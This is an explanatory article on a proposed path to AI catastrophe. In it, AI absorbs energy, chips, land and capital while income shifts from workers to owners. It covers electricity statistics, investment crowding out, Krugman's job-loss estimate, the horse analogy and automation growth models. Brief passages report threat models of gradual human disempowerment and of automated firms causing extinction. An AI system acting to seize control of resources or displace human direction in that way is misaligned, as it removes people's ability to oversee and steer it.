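# Resource exhaustion and concentrated wealth as a path to catastrophe from AI

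## The scenario and the economics behind it

One proposed route from artificial intelligence (AI) to catastrophe combines resource exhaustion with concentrated wealth. In this scenario, AI takes a growing share of the world's energy, land, hardware and capital, a small group of owners collects the gains, and most people lose their income and then their influence. Ordinary buying, selling and investing by firms would be enough to cause this, even if no machine escaped control and nobody intended harm. The idea grew out of the old argument about machines and jobs, and writers on AI safety have treated it as a possible threat to humanity since the mid-2010s.

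People usually tell it as one story. It contains five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. AI absorbs a large and growing part of the world's scarce resources.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of machines, land and firms.
3. Ownership of those assets concentrates in few hands.
4. Many people can no longer afford necessities.
5. The losers cannot reverse any of this.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. AI could use enormous amounts of electricity and still leave workers better off, as long as firms still need people for something important. Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that labour's share of national income could even grow in that case. Income could shift to owners in a country where everyone is an owner. A handful of people could own nearly everything while food and housing stay cheap. People who cannot pay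 the rent may still be able to vote, strike or revolt.

The claims also don't have to come true in a strict order. AI's demand for land and electricity directly affects whether people can afford necessities, because it raises prices while lost wages reduce what households can spend. People could also lose power without going hungry, if they lived comfortably on government transfers but had no say over whether the transfers continued.

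*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the two halves of this scenario as separate pathways. In one, energy-hungry data centres rely on carbon-intensive power and damage the environment. In the other, AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford to survive. Chin does not estimate the probability of either. The combined scenario links them through price, because buyers who earn more from a megawatt of power or a hectare of land can outbid people who need it to live.

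Chin explains the energy problem in terms of training models, and popular versions of the scenario often mention only training. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data before anyone uses the model. Running the model afterwards, which engineers call inference, also takes energy, because every answer requires computation. A machine that has taken over a person's job draws power for every hour it works, so the energy used for inference grows as AI replaces more labour. A forecast based only on training would miss this growth.

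### The economic terms

Economists divide national income into the labour share, which goes to people for working, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of productive assets, from a barber's chair and scissors to factory equipment. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the US labour share has been around 60 per cent for over a century. Trammell and Patel put the capital share in rich countries at 20 to 40 per cent.

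In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals their marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. The same rule sets the return on a machine. A carpenter gets a lot of use out of a first hammer, less out of a second, and very little out of a third, because they have only two hands. As hammers become plentiful, each extra one is worth less and the carpenter's labor becomes more valuable. Across an economy, investing in more capital likewise lowers the return on capital and raises wages.

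How far the return falls decides who comes out ahead. Write *K* for the amount of capital, *r* for the yearly return on each unit, *L* for the amount of labour and *w* for the wage. Capital income divided by labour income is then

(*r* × *K*) / (*w* × *L*).

Suppose capital per worker doubles. If the return on capital relative to wages (*r*/*w*) falls by more than half, the capital share falls, and capital and labour are gross complements. If *r*/*w* falls by less than half, the capital share rises, and they are gross substitutes. Left and right shoes are the extreme case of complements, since extra left shoes are nearly worthless without right shoes to match.

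Trammell and Patel illustrate the point with a desert where a small group owns all the oases and lives well by selling water. If the owners keep digging new oases until the desert becomes a swamp, they will have many times more water to sell, but the price will have fallen by an even larger factor, so together they will earn less than when they began. Robots that could do any job would break this pattern. A new robot would be useful even without an available human worker, so its owners could keep adding more without ruining their own market. The claim that income moves to owners depends on whether AI turns capital from a complement of labour into a substitute for it.

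A fixed factor is an input, such as land, whose supply investment can expand only slowly or not at all. Fixed factors earn rent, which in economics means income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. For example, the owner of the only field beside a new railway station might accept £2,000 a year to let people park there, but commuters pay him £50,000. The other £48,000 is rent, and paying it does not create a second field. If a data-centre company then offers £80,000 for the field, the commuters lose their parking. This is an example of crowding out, in which one user's demand raises the price of an input and others use less of it.

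The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The average gap between two randomly chosen people's incomes, as a fraction of average income, is twice the Gini, and the same holds for wealth. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth, so the wealth of two random Americans differs, on average, by one and a half times the national mean. The highest income Gini they report is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Because wealth is much more concentrated than wages, a shift from wages to capital income makes incomes more unequal even if nobody's holdings change.

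Who owns something matters less when it earns little. Trammell and Patel note that two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but this adds very little to American inequality because carrots are such a small part of the economy.

The last concept is the subsistence wage, which is just enough to buy what a person needs to live. Nothing in how markets set wages prevents a worker's marginal product from falling below it, and this has already happened to one large workforce.

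### From Leontief's horses to gradual disempowerment

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the comparison between human workers and horses famous. According to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, he was using it by 1966. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that while farmers were switching to tractors, the harvest per horse rose every year because there were fewer and fewer horses to divide it by. This made horses look more productive even as their cost-effectiveness relative to tractors kept falling. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, used the comparison to forecast that people would lose their central role in production as horses had.

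Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced the stagecoach. Trains eliminated some jobs for horses but created others, such as hauling goods to and from the station. But the internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly everything a horse did, and by 1960 about three million horses and mules were left.

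Many economists reply that workers always keep a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to the machine. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses a small example to show why this didn't save the horse. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of transport and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough should give one to the horse and use the time this frees on the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer does better without the horse. A worker can therefore have a comparative advantage in a job that doesn't pay enough to live on.

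The example has a weakness, which came up in the discussion under the essay. Tractors also made feed cheaper, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which raises the question of why the cost of keeping a horse didn't fall along with the value of its work. The essay's author suggested that other costs, such as shelter and the farmer's time, had stayed high, and conceded that this weakens the analogy, since advanced AI might make a much wider range of the things people need cheaper. The horse example shows that a wage can fall below subsistence, but whether a human wage would do so depends on the price of necessities, which depends partly on fixed factors such as land.

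Leontief's forecast about people has failed so far. US unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and has mostly stayed far below that since. Median real wages have not fallen, though the same essay notes that they have hardly risen above their 1979 level. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that similar fears were strong in 1927 and 1964. That record is good reason to be wary of the next prediction, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because demand for horses also held up until 1900.

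Brynjolfsson and McAfee object that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt, and they write that Leontief missed important differences of this kind. He had noted some of them in his 1979 article, where he wrote that human beings "are not horses" and can reason and vote. Both sides think human labour could lose much of its importance, and both look to politics to protect people if it does. The catastrophe scenario therefore depends on the claim that the losers cannot reverse their position, and the comparison with horses provides no evidence about that.

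Later writers added other steps to the argument. In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on "multipolar" outcomes, where no single agent takes over the world, the philosopher Nick Bostrom added that cheaply copyable machine workers would drag human wages down towards the cost of a copy, perhaps below subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) added factors in fixed supply, with machines bidding up the prices of land and energy until ordinary people can't afford them. In March 2021 the researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes a "production web" of automated companies that leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being to blame. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument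 from the economy to culture and the state, and argued that losses in one would speed up losses in the others. In December 2025 Trammell and Patel argued that once capital can fully replace labour, nearly everything ends up with the heirs of whoever was richest at the time, unless governments tax capital heavily.

### Three grades of outcome

Between them, these writers describe three different disasters. In the mildest, relative marginalisation, most people's share of income shrinks but they can still live well. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows fast and looks healthy by the usual measures while people direct less and less of it. Absolute deprivation is much worse, because most people can no longer afford necessities, however rich the economy is as a whole. In permanent disempowerment, most people irreversibly lose the ability to change their position. This can follow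 from relative marginalisation, even while people live comfortably, or from absolute deprivation, though a destitute population can also recover.

Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, for example several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Absolute deprivation across much of the world would almost certainly meet this definition, but relative marginalisation would not unless it also brought down governments.

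Existential risk is a narrower idea, because the harm must be permanent. Bostrom's definition covers outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He excludes a conventional world war or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By either definition, mass deprivation that ends after twenty years is terrible but not existential. Of the three grades, only permanent disempowerment could qualify. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it does, even if everyone remains well fed, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources to its own ends.

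That argument works best for the case they have in mind, where power passes from humans to AI systems. It is less clear if a small group of human owners keeps control. Humanity's potential then survives in some form, and whether it has been destroyed depends on what the owners do with it and how much it matters whether everyone else has a say. Bostrom's wording, unlike Ord's, raises a further difficulty, because thriving machines would arguably count as intelligent life that came from Earth.

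## What AI consumes now, and what that costs everyone else

The scenario's first claim is about resources. People often say that AI is "exhausting" them, which can mean three different things. A stock can be used up, as when miners dig all the ore out of a mine. A system can reach its capacity, as when a power grid can't connect new customers until someone builds more lines, even though it will deliver as much electricity tomorrow as it did today. Or richer buyers can outbid everyone else for a resource that hasn't run out.

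Data centres have filled some local power grids to capacity, and their demand for one kind of memory chip has exceeded supply, but there is hardly any evidence that AI is using up the world's stock of any resource. The evidence that data centres outbid other users is newer and more disputed than the evidence of these local and chip shortages, but it matters most for the scenario because higher prices can affect people who live nowhere near a data centre.

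### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, publishes the standard figures for electricity use, which cover all data centres, including those that store photos and stream films. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) quotes the agency's estimate for 2024. The later totals come from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and the 2025 share of world demand comes from another IEA page. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

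| Year | Electricity used by data centres | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | about 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.5% |
| 2030 (projected) | 950 TWh | about 3% |

The projected total for 2030 is slightly more than Japan uses today.

Figures for AI alone are much less reliable. The IEA says electricity consumption by data centres built specifically for AI rose by 50 per cent in 2025 and will triple by 2030. A brief titled *IEA*, on the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, attributes to the agency a 2030 figure of about 465 TWh. If both are right, these centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, roughly a third of all data-centre electricity and half a per cent of the world's. Ordinary data centres also run some AI, so even a precise figure for the specialised ones would not measure all of AI's consumption.

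Data centres account for a small share of the growth in world electricity demand, though their growth rate can make AI look like a bigger part of the energy problem than it is. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand grew by 17 per cent for data centres and 3 per cent worldwide. But 3 per cent of the world's electricity is more than 900 TWh, and data centres added only about 70, so more than nine-tenths of the increase came from other uses. Investors seem to agree. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found no general lift for energy companies, because AI's demand is too small compared with the whole sector. Some companies' shares did move more closely with AI, including those of gas turbine and electrical equipment makers and some nuclear firms.

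The IEA's figures don't separate the electricity used to train models from the electricity used to run them. The agency says that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often and how intensively people use AI, and it has asked technology companies for more systematic disclosure.

### Water, land, minerals and chips

Water is expensive to move, so a data centre's effect on it depends on the local supply. An aquifer is the closest thing to a stock that data centres could use up, because people can pump water out faster than rain replaces it. Marciniak describes a dispute over a data centre that Google planned at Cerrillos, Chile. In February 2024 an environmental court partially annulled the project's approval and required the assessment to consider how climate change would affect the Central Santiago Aquifer. Google withdrew the design and announced a new one that would use air cooling.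 Air cooling generally takes more electricity, so the change moves some of the burden from the aquifer to the grid.

Data centres need little land. By 2027 a single rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak power demand of 65 households, according to the IEA. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that developers in many places struggle to get enough reliable power, while land is less of a constraint. If AI keeps growing for decades, the land under the power stations and solar farms that supply data centres could matter far more.

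The IEA is concerned that a small number of producers, notably in China, supply critical mineral inputs for power electronics. Governments have restricted trade in some of these inputs. A country can cut off exports while it still has plenty of ore, so this supply-chain risk is weak evidence of how much ore is left.

Chips and turbines are better examples of flows at their limit. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, ran short over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, partly because developers who can't get a grid connection want to generate power on site. Factories can expand to meet this demand, but that takes years.

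### If the growth continued

A simple calculation shows why a share of 1.5 per cent is not entirely reassuring. If 485 TWh is 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, the world uses about 32,300 TWh, or 67 times as much as data centres do. At the 2025 growth rate of 17 per cent a year, the number of years *t* until data centres alone used that much is given by

485 × 1.17^*t* = 32,300,

so *t* is about 27, and the date is around 2052. For AI-focused centres, starting from the rough figure of 155 TWh and growing by 50 per cent a year, it would take only 13 years.

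The International Energy Agency's projection for 2030 implies that electricity use will grow by an average of about 14 per cent a year for all data centres and 25 per cent for AI-focused ones, which is half the AI-focused centres' growth rate in 2025. The agency thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment have made faster growth less likely in the next few years, but that growth could be faster after 2030 if investment relieves those shortages.

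Money would run short as well. Using 32,300 TWh in a year means drawing about 3,700 gigawatts (GW) continuously. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $8.2 billion for a 0.2 GW campus, that capacity would cost about $150 trillion to build. All the fixed assets in the United States, including houses, factories and cars, are worth just over $100 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *The speed at which AI might reduce demand for labour* (2026). The owners would also have to replace the chips every few years. Nobody would lend on that scale unless AI had already transformed the economy, and in that case the world would probably be generating far more electricity than it does now.

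The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume.

Despite these savings, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If each task needed a tenth of the energy, the centres must have done the equivalent of about fifteen times as many of the old tasks. The main providers reported only three times as many active users, so the rest of the growth came from heavier use, including training and newer applications. Generating video, reasoning at length or acting as an "agent" that carries out a job in many steps can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply.

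When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. Economists call this rebound. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that if AI causes explosive growth, the increase in activity across the economy would probably far outweigh any gain in efficiency. The IEA's modelling suggests a much milder effect. It estimates that growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, while known uses of AI in industry and elsewhere could save about 3 per cent of final energy consumption if companies adopted them widely. The IEA builds its estimate from AI's effects on individual tasks, a method that rules out explosive growth, so its figures can't be used to refute O'Neill and colleagues. Rebound has clearly outweighed efficiency gains inside data centres, but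 whether it does so in the wider economy depends mostly on how fast AI makes the economy grow.

### Electricity bills, queues and memory prices

A new data centre can raise or lower electricity prices, depending on whether the region has spare capacity. Power stations and lines are expensive to build even if they are not fully used, so in a region with spare capacity a large, steady customer helps pay for them and can lower everyone's bills. In a region without it, the utility has to build more, which can raise bills. The IEA warns that data centres are a particular problem in this case because companies can build them faster than utilities can build power lines, and often reserve a larger connection than they use at first.

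Virginia has one of the largest clusters of data centres in the world. A forecast commissioned by the state legislature's audit commission, and summarised by Marciniak, found that demand for electricity there could double within ten years if nothing constrained it, mainly because of data centres. It found that data centres were paying the full cost of serving them under existing rates, but estimated that investment to meet future demand, together with higher energy prices, could still add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs at Dominion Energy, the local utility. This increase is a projection and has not yet been measured. It would be an ordinary case of crowding out, because households buy from the same system as data centres and help to pay when the next unit of power costs more than the last.

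Crowding out can also happen without any change in price. In West London, the grid operators allocated connections first come, first served, and data centres along the M4 motorway took much of the capacity. From 2022, some housing developers heard that they might have to wait until 2037 for electricity. Population growth and other new demand contributed to the shortage. The warnings began in the year ChatGPT came out, so ordinary cloud computing must have contributed more to them than the recent AI boom did. In Ireland, data centres' share of national electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, and contracts already signed could take it to 31 per cent by 2034. Because data centres are concentrated in this way, a country can have a serious problem even though they use only 1.5 per cent of the world's power.

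Higher memory prices spread the cost further, because manufacturers sell memory on a world market. The New York Fed (2026) found that AI demand had been pushing prices up for about two years and that the increases, including those for memory chips, were now reaching buyers of consumer electronics. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, the economist Paul Krugman describes a "RAM apocalypse" that is hurting carmakers and PC makers, and he treats it as one of several ways in which AI is crowding out other activity.

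More expensive laptops add little to the risk of catastrophe, because a household can keep its old computer for another two years, and by then new factories may have eased the shortage. Electricity and housing are harder to put off, and the AI boom may affect them most through interest rates.

### What the buildout costs

Data centres compete for savings as well as for power. When banks and pension funds lend more to data centres, they have less to lend for building flats, unless total saving rises.

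Van Nieuwerburgh begins with the cost of a single campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much power as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use. The buildings cost about $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission lines and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. He assumes that 70 per cent of the capacity goes to training on specialised chips, for which the computing equipment costs about $40 million per megawatt, or $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

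In his draft of March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh scaled this up to 200 GW of new American capacity and arrived at $8.2 trillion, or about 2.8 per cent of GDP a year. By September he had raised the estimate to $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, a figure published by the Brookings Institution and reported in Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history*. That averages 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 2.2 per cent for American railways between 1870 and 1890. The total rose even though he now expected less new capacity. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* reports 183 GW, against about 57 GW installed today.

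Much of this may never happen, because the estimate depends on projects that developers have announced or planned, and they don't finish all of them. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* that American data-centre investment in 2027 will be between $360 billion and $930 billion, depending on how many new plans appear. Van Nieuwerburgh's total averages almost $1.3 trillion a year, so spending would have to keep rising steeply after 2027 to reach it.

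Customers would also have to pay for the buildout. Marciniak estimates that the AI industry needs about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, currently take in about $100 billion a year between them, and their revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 per cent every year to reach that figure. Marciniak notes that when American telecommunications companies overestimated demand, their capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. A similar bust would hurt lenders and could cause a recession, but it would also free power, chips and savings for other uses, so the scenario depends on the buildout paying off or at least continuing.

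Five large technology companies are expected to spend more on capital investment in 2026 than their operations bring in. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) gives Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, and they forecast $801 billion for 2026. That spending took up 38 per cent of their operating cash flow in 2020 and 69 per cent in 2025, and it is expected to reach 113 per cent in 2026. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicts that firms will rely more on debt, though it describes the risks to financial stability as moderate.

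High interest rates don't deter these borrowers much. To pay for Hyperion, a data centre of about 2 GW, Meta set up a joint venture that borrowed $27 billion at 6.58 per cent. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed directly for at least one percentage point less, but it preferred to keep the debt off its balance sheet. Krugman adds that interest matters less for chips than for buildings. A chip has to pay for itself within a few years because it soon becomes obsolete, whereas the builder of a block of flats recovers the cost over decades and pays interest the whole time. When both compete for the same savings and rates rise, the flats are cancelled first.

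### Does AI displace other investment?

In October 2026 Krugman argued that this was already happening on a large scale. He compared American business investment in information technology and software since the start of 2023, as a share of GDP, with all other business investment. Technology investment had risen sharply while the rest had fallen. In the technology boom of the 1990s, he found, investment outside technology grew as well, mostly because foreigners sent so much capital to the United States. He sees no comparable inflow in today's balance-of-payments figures.

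US construction has also shifted towards data centres. Henderson's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* reports an analysis of Census Bureau data by the news service Stateline. Over two years, the annual value of new data-centre construction rose by $48 billion to $85 billion, while that of new houses and apartments fell by $29 billion. All construction other than data centres fell by 8 per cent.

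These figures show that AI construction rose while other private construction fell, but other causes could explain part of the fall. Naked Science's *Лауреат Нобелевской премии по экономике выяснил, что бум нейросетей ворует инвестиции*, a Russian news report on Krugman's argument, puts the drop in other private construction at $120 billion and the rise in AI construction at $51 billion. Data-centre buildings therefore can't account for the whole drop dollar for dollar, although Krugman would answer that most AI spending goes on equipment and software, which also draws on savings. The United States also had high tariffs, large government deficits and mass deportations in this period, and about 13 per cent of its construction workers were undocumented. These could have held back homebuilding even without new data centres.

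Another objection, from the Russian report, is that other Chinese industries keep expanding even though data centres in China are increasing their electricity use at least as fast as those in America. But China saves a far larger part of its income than the United States does, so it can pay for more investment of every kind at once. This weakens the objection and, if anything, suggests that crowding out depends more on a country's supply of savings than on AI itself.

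Interest rates should show the effect most directly. Krugman thinks the AI boom is the main reason for the recent surge in long-term rates. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) fits an economic model to the investment figures and estimates that expectations about AI raise the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point. The real effect could be larger or smaller. If mortgage rates rose by the same amount, a family buying a home with a $400,000 thirty-year loan at 7 per cent instead of 6.5 would pay about $130 more a month, several times the highest estimated increase in Virginia's electricity bills.

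If Krugman is right and data centres took savings and workers that other investors wanted, then without data centres those investors would have built more and the economy would have grown anyway. In that case, a popular argument for the boom can't be fully true. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers", since AI investment accounted for nearly all measured growth in late 2025. Yglesias (2026) similarly criticises commentators who subtract data centres from GDP growth and assume that nothing would have replaced them. The subtraction also overstates AI's contribution to output because, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out, much of the hardware is imported.

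The disagreement depends on how much slack the economy has. When many people are out of work, data centres can hire them without taking workers from other projects. Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, by the economist Noah Smith, argues that AI spending propped up demand when tariffs and uncertainty might otherwise have caused a slump. Krugman accepts that crowding out requires an economy near full employment, but he says the United States is in that position, with fairly low unemployment and elevated inflation. Smith may well be right about the early part of the boom, but rising memory prices and borrowing costs suggest that Krugman is closer to right about late 2026, at least for America.

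How long this lasts depends on whether supply catches up with AI's demand. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) acknowledges that AI is absorbing construction capacity, chips, electricity and skilled labour, but predicts that new capital and automation will lower costs later. Factories and power lines built for AI could eventually serve other users, but not if AI's demand keeps growing faster than supply. Nobody can tell yet which will happen.

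### Krugman's ten million workers

Krugman's second argument is about jobs, and he traces the reasoning to the early economist David Ricardo. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker. At that ratio, the $8.2 billion invested in one AI campus would support more than 10,000 jobs in the rest of the economy, while a finished data centre employs between 50 and 150 people. Applying this comparison to the whole buildout, Krugman estimates that the capital will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would have elsewhere.

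He expects people who might have worked with that capital to look for other jobs, and the competition to push wages down and weaken labour's bargaining position. He does not predict ten million unemployed. The Irish Times leaves out this distinction when it retells his calculation and describes a hole of 10.9 million in the labour force, larger than the population of Sweden.

The calculation is crude in ways that mostly exaggerate the job losses. The $700,000 average includes housing, and a house provides no jobs once it's built, so moving money from houses to data centres eliminates fewer permanent jobs than the average implies. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years. If companies spend $10.3 trillion by 2032, a good part of the equipment will be scrap by then, so it makes little sense to count it as capital that could still support jobs. Krugman seems to allow for some of this,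 since dividing the full $10.3 trillion by $700,000 would give almost 15 million jobs.

Building the data centres takes far more people than running them. In a reply to an earlier post by Krugman, Smith pointed out that construction employment had grown since late 2022, most of all in the trades needed for data centres, and that construction wages had risen faster than the national average in 2026. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will need another 500,000 construction and trades workers by 2030. He also notes that data centres pay local taxes, which Loudoun County in Virginia has spent on schools, libraries and roads. These gains are real, but 500,000 is a twentieth of ten million, and the jobs last only while construction continues.

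Suppose Krugman's figure is right anyway. Ten million workers at $700,000 each means $7 trillion less capital in the rest of the economy, or about 7 per cent of the national total. In the standard textbook model, the percentage fall in wages is roughly the percentage fall in capital multiplied by the capital share. With a capital share of 20 to 40 per cent, wages would be between 1.5 and 3 per cent lower than otherwise. Most workers would notice that loss, which would come on top of higher rents and electricity bills, but the average wage in a rich country would still be far above subsistence.

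This calculation leaves out what the data centres produce, as does Krugman's comparison of jobs. A hydroelectric dam also employs very few people for its cost, but thousands may work in factories that run on its power. Wages could rise despite the lost capital if AI complements workers elsewhere, but if it replaces them, the damage to wages could be many times larger than the damage from crowding out.

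## How automation moves income from workers to owners

A self-driving lorry adds a driver's labour to the economy as well as a lorry. Korinek and Stiglitz built a small economic model that explains why wages fall when machines like this arrive and who gets the income that workers lose.

The economy produces output *Y* from labour and from capital *K*, such as buildings and ordinary equipment. Labour is the sum of human labour *H* and machine labour *M*:

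*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*).

Because the model adds *M* to *H*, an employer doesn't care which of them does the work, and both earn the same wage. The model also assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output.

Suppose a firm adds one very small unit of machine labour. Output rises by that unit's marginal product, and the machine's owner is paid exactly that amount. Everyone else's combined income therefore stays the same, but its division changes. More labour competes to work with the same buildings and equipment, so the wage falls and the return on capital rises. Since the total hasn't changed, workers lose exactly what the owners of capital gain.

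The algebra is short. Write *F*<sub>L</sub> for the marginal product of labour and *F*<sub>K</sub> for that of capital. With constant returns, payments to labour and capital use up the whole of output:

(*H* + *M*) × *F*<sub>L</sub> + *K* × *F*<sub>K</sub> = *Y*.

When *M* rises slightly, the right-hand side grows by *F*<sub>L</sub>. The left-hand side grows by the newcomer's pay, also *F*<sub>L</sub>, plus any change in what the others earn. Those changes must cancel out:

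(*H* + *M*) × *F*<sub>LL</sub> + *K* × *F*<sub>KL</sub> = 0.

Here *F*<sub>LL</sub> is the change in the wage, which is negative, and *F*<sub>KL</sub> is the change in the return on capital, which is positive.

A common textbook formula, *Y* = *K*^0.4 × (*H* + *M*)^0.6, puts numbers on this. Human labour stays at 1 throughout.

| Capital *K* | Machine labour *M* | Output | Wage | Human share of income |
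|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.455 | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 4 | 3 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 15% |
| 8 | 7 | 8.00 | 0.60 | 7.5% |

In the second row, machines have doubled the supply of labour. Output is up by half, but people who live on wages have lost 0.145, a quarter of their income, while the owners of the old capital have gained 0.206. The gain is larger than the loss because the zero-sum result is exact only for a very small addition of machines. If *M* rises from 0 to 0.01, people lose 0.0024 and the owners gain the same amount. With larger additions, each new machine also lowers the earnings of the machines already there, which accounts for the remaining 0.061.

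In the third row, owners have doubled their capital as well. Each worker, human or machine, has as much capital to work with as at the start, so the wage is back at 0.60. The human share of income is still 30 per cent because half of all wages go to the machines. In national accounts, those wages would count as capital income, making the capital share 70 per cent.

Krugman's argument about data centres fits the same model. Servers that do office work are closer to *M* than to *K*, and if they divert savings from other investment, part of the growth in *M* comes out of *K*. His ten million jobs imply a 7 per cent loss of *K*, which would lower the wage in the second row from 0.455 to 0.442. Competition from the machines lowers the wage about ten times as much as this loss of capital does.

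### Growth without new inventions

Saving alone can't normally keep an economy growing, because the return on extra capital falls until all of a country's saving goes on replacing what wears out. Further growth then has to come from better technology. This limit disappears if firms can build labour as well as capital. They can double both, as in the last two rows of the table, and the return on investment stays the same. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that such an economy could grow exponentially just by reinvesting part of its income.

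In the simplest version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the human wage stays the same even as the human share of income falls towards zero. They remark that this wouldn't be too bad for workers who cared only about their absolute income. The result depends on capital keeping pace with machine labour. If capital adjusts slowly, wages fall in the meantime, and they cite research suggesting that the adjustment could take decades. If firms build up capital early because they expect the machines, wages may rise for a while. If production also needs a fixed factor such as land, wages would eventually fall and stay down.

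Ray and Mookherjee (2021) reach a similar result without assuming that robots are perfect copies of workers. In their model, people can keep buying more shares or machines, but they can't accumulate skills in the same way, because a skill belongs to one person with one working life. If every sector can technically be automated, robots can help make more robots, and some households are patient enough to keep saving, the labour share goes to zero in the long run. Machines displace people gradually, and real wages could keep rising throughout. The result also requires people to keep dividing their spending in roughly the same way as they get richer, which matters for the demand for human services.

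### Have capital and labour been substitutes?

The table assumes that machines can do everything a worker does. For ordinary capital, economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms swap capital for labour. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, and the elasticity is about 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

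If capital per worker doubles in a country where capital receives 40 per cent of income, the effect on that share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return on capital falls so far relative to wages that the share drops to 25 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the share rises to almost 49 per cent.

Albrecht reports that most empirical estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are well below 1. This is why many economists rejected the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that accumulating wealth would by itself raise capital's share of income.

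Those estimates cover equipment that needed operators, such as lorries and looms, so they can't rule out a change once equipment no longer needs them. But the historical record puts the burden of proof on those who predict the change, and they can't meet it by assuming that AI will become a perfect substitute for people. Albrecht complains in *You are not a horse* that many arguments rely entirely on this assumption, since the conclusion follows directly from it.

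### Wages can fall before machines can do everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) drop the assumption that machines can do all work from the start. They divide jobs into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need to perform them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of computation, which rises over time, and people have to do the rest. The tasks are complements, so an economy that is very good at some of them still needs the others. Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can.

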